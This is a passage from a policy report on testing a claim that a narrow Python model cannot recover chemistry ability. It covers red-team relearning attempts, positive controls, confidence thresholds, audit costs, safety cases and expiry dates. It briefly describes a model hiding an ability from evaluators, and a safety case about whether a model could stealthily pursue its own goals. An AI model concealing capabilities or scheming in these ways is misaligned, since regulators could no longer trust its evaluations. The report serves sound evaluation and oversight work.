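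5. Two teams try to restore chemistry, any other subject that the regulator considers dangerous, three fields chosen at random, and any field where a probe scored above its control. Each team makes 40 attempts per field, with varied data and settings.
6. The teams apply the same procedure to 60 positive controls.

For the outside tasks, suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the success rate is below 2% in all ten fields at once. One way is to require 99.5% confidence in each field. With 1,000 tasks per field, the model may then succeed at no more than nine in any field.

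An honest developer would be much more likely to fail a smaller test. With 300 tasks per field, a regulator would need to see no successes to have the same confidence. A model that succeeded at 0.1% of tasks, far below the limit, would then have only a 5% chance of passing in all ten fields, whereas it would almost certainly pass with 1,000 tasks per field.

For relearning, the regulator could require the Python model to need at least half as much chemistry text as the Python-only reference. The reference needed 500 million tokens in the earlier example, so the Python model passes if none of the 80 attempts reaches 60% within 250 million tokens. The 80 attempts would cost about $1,750 in GPU time under the earlier assumptions. Making 80 attempts on each of the 60 controls would cost at most about $105,000, and probably much less, because the teams can stop working on a control as soon as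 they restore its ability.

If the teams succeed with all 60 controls, the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate is about 5%. Suppose the regulator initially put the chance that the model had kept its chemistry capability at 50%, based on the training history, and that 95% of narrow models pass the test. A pass then lowers that chance to about 5%. Under the invented costs, this is just below the 6% limit for customer fine-tuning but above the 1% limit for releasing the weights. If the regulator had started at 90%, a pass would lower the chance to only 32%, which is too high for either.

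Choosing the fields at random discourages a developer from removing only the subjects it expects the teams to test. It doesn't replace broad testing, because if the model kept recoverable ability in two of the ten fields, three random choices would miss both 47% of the time.

Some of these numbers follow from others by arithmetic, but several are value judgements that a tester has no special authority to make.

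| Choice | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance that the claim is false | 6% | Value judgement about the two errors |
| Highest acceptable success rate outside Python | 2% | Value judgement about useful ability |
| Confidence for the ten fields together | 95% | Convention, and a value judgement |
| Tasks per field | 1,000 | Arithmetic, and fairness to honest developers |
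| Recovery cost compared with the Python-only model | At least half | Value judgement |
| Positive controls | 60 | Arithmetic, from the false-pass rate needed |
| Validity | 12 months | Judgement about how fast methods improve |

Companies have mostly avoided setting such numbers themselves. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 policies, and each scored below 25% for how well it defined the company's risk tolerance.

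Computation would be a small part of the cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of a single AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. A limited audit would be too weak for this protocol because it can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. The regulator should choose the tester and arrange payment, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

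### The written argument and its expiry date

The developer should also submit a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of two types that apply here. In the first, the developer argues that a system could cause serious harm but that controls prevent it. This argument depends on assumptions such as nobody stealing the weights. In the second, the developer argues that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. The developer could use the first type if it keeps the Python model on its own servers, but would need the second if it releases the weights.

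Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has two steps, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). First, a model would need both great stealth and a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Second, tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The outside reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and about some of the ways it could be wrong. This helps a regulator see which result would defeat the argument.

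For the Python model, the developer might argue that customers can't get useful chemistry from it because it shows no chemistry ability, restoring that ability takes at least 250 million tokens, and the service allows far fewer. These reasons assume that the ten fields represent the rest, that the controls resemble the ways this model could hide an ability, and that nobody knows a much better fine-tuning method. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires developers to state and justify such assumptions.

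Acceptance should lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that a regulator or auditor automatically downgrades after any important change. Tse and colleagues would repeat the relevant tests after changes to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A fixed expiry date is also useful because attack methods improve even if the model stays the same. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, repeated negative findings build confidence that a country is free of poliovirus, but older findings similarly count for less because the virus might have arrived since.

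An expiry date works for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model if it fails the next test. It does little for released weights, which people can go on using after the certificate lapses. A regulator deciding whether to accept a claim about released weights has to allow for years of cheaper computation and better methods. If the price of computation halves every two years, recovering a capability that costs $1 million to recover today will cost $125,000 in six years, even if nobody finds a better method.
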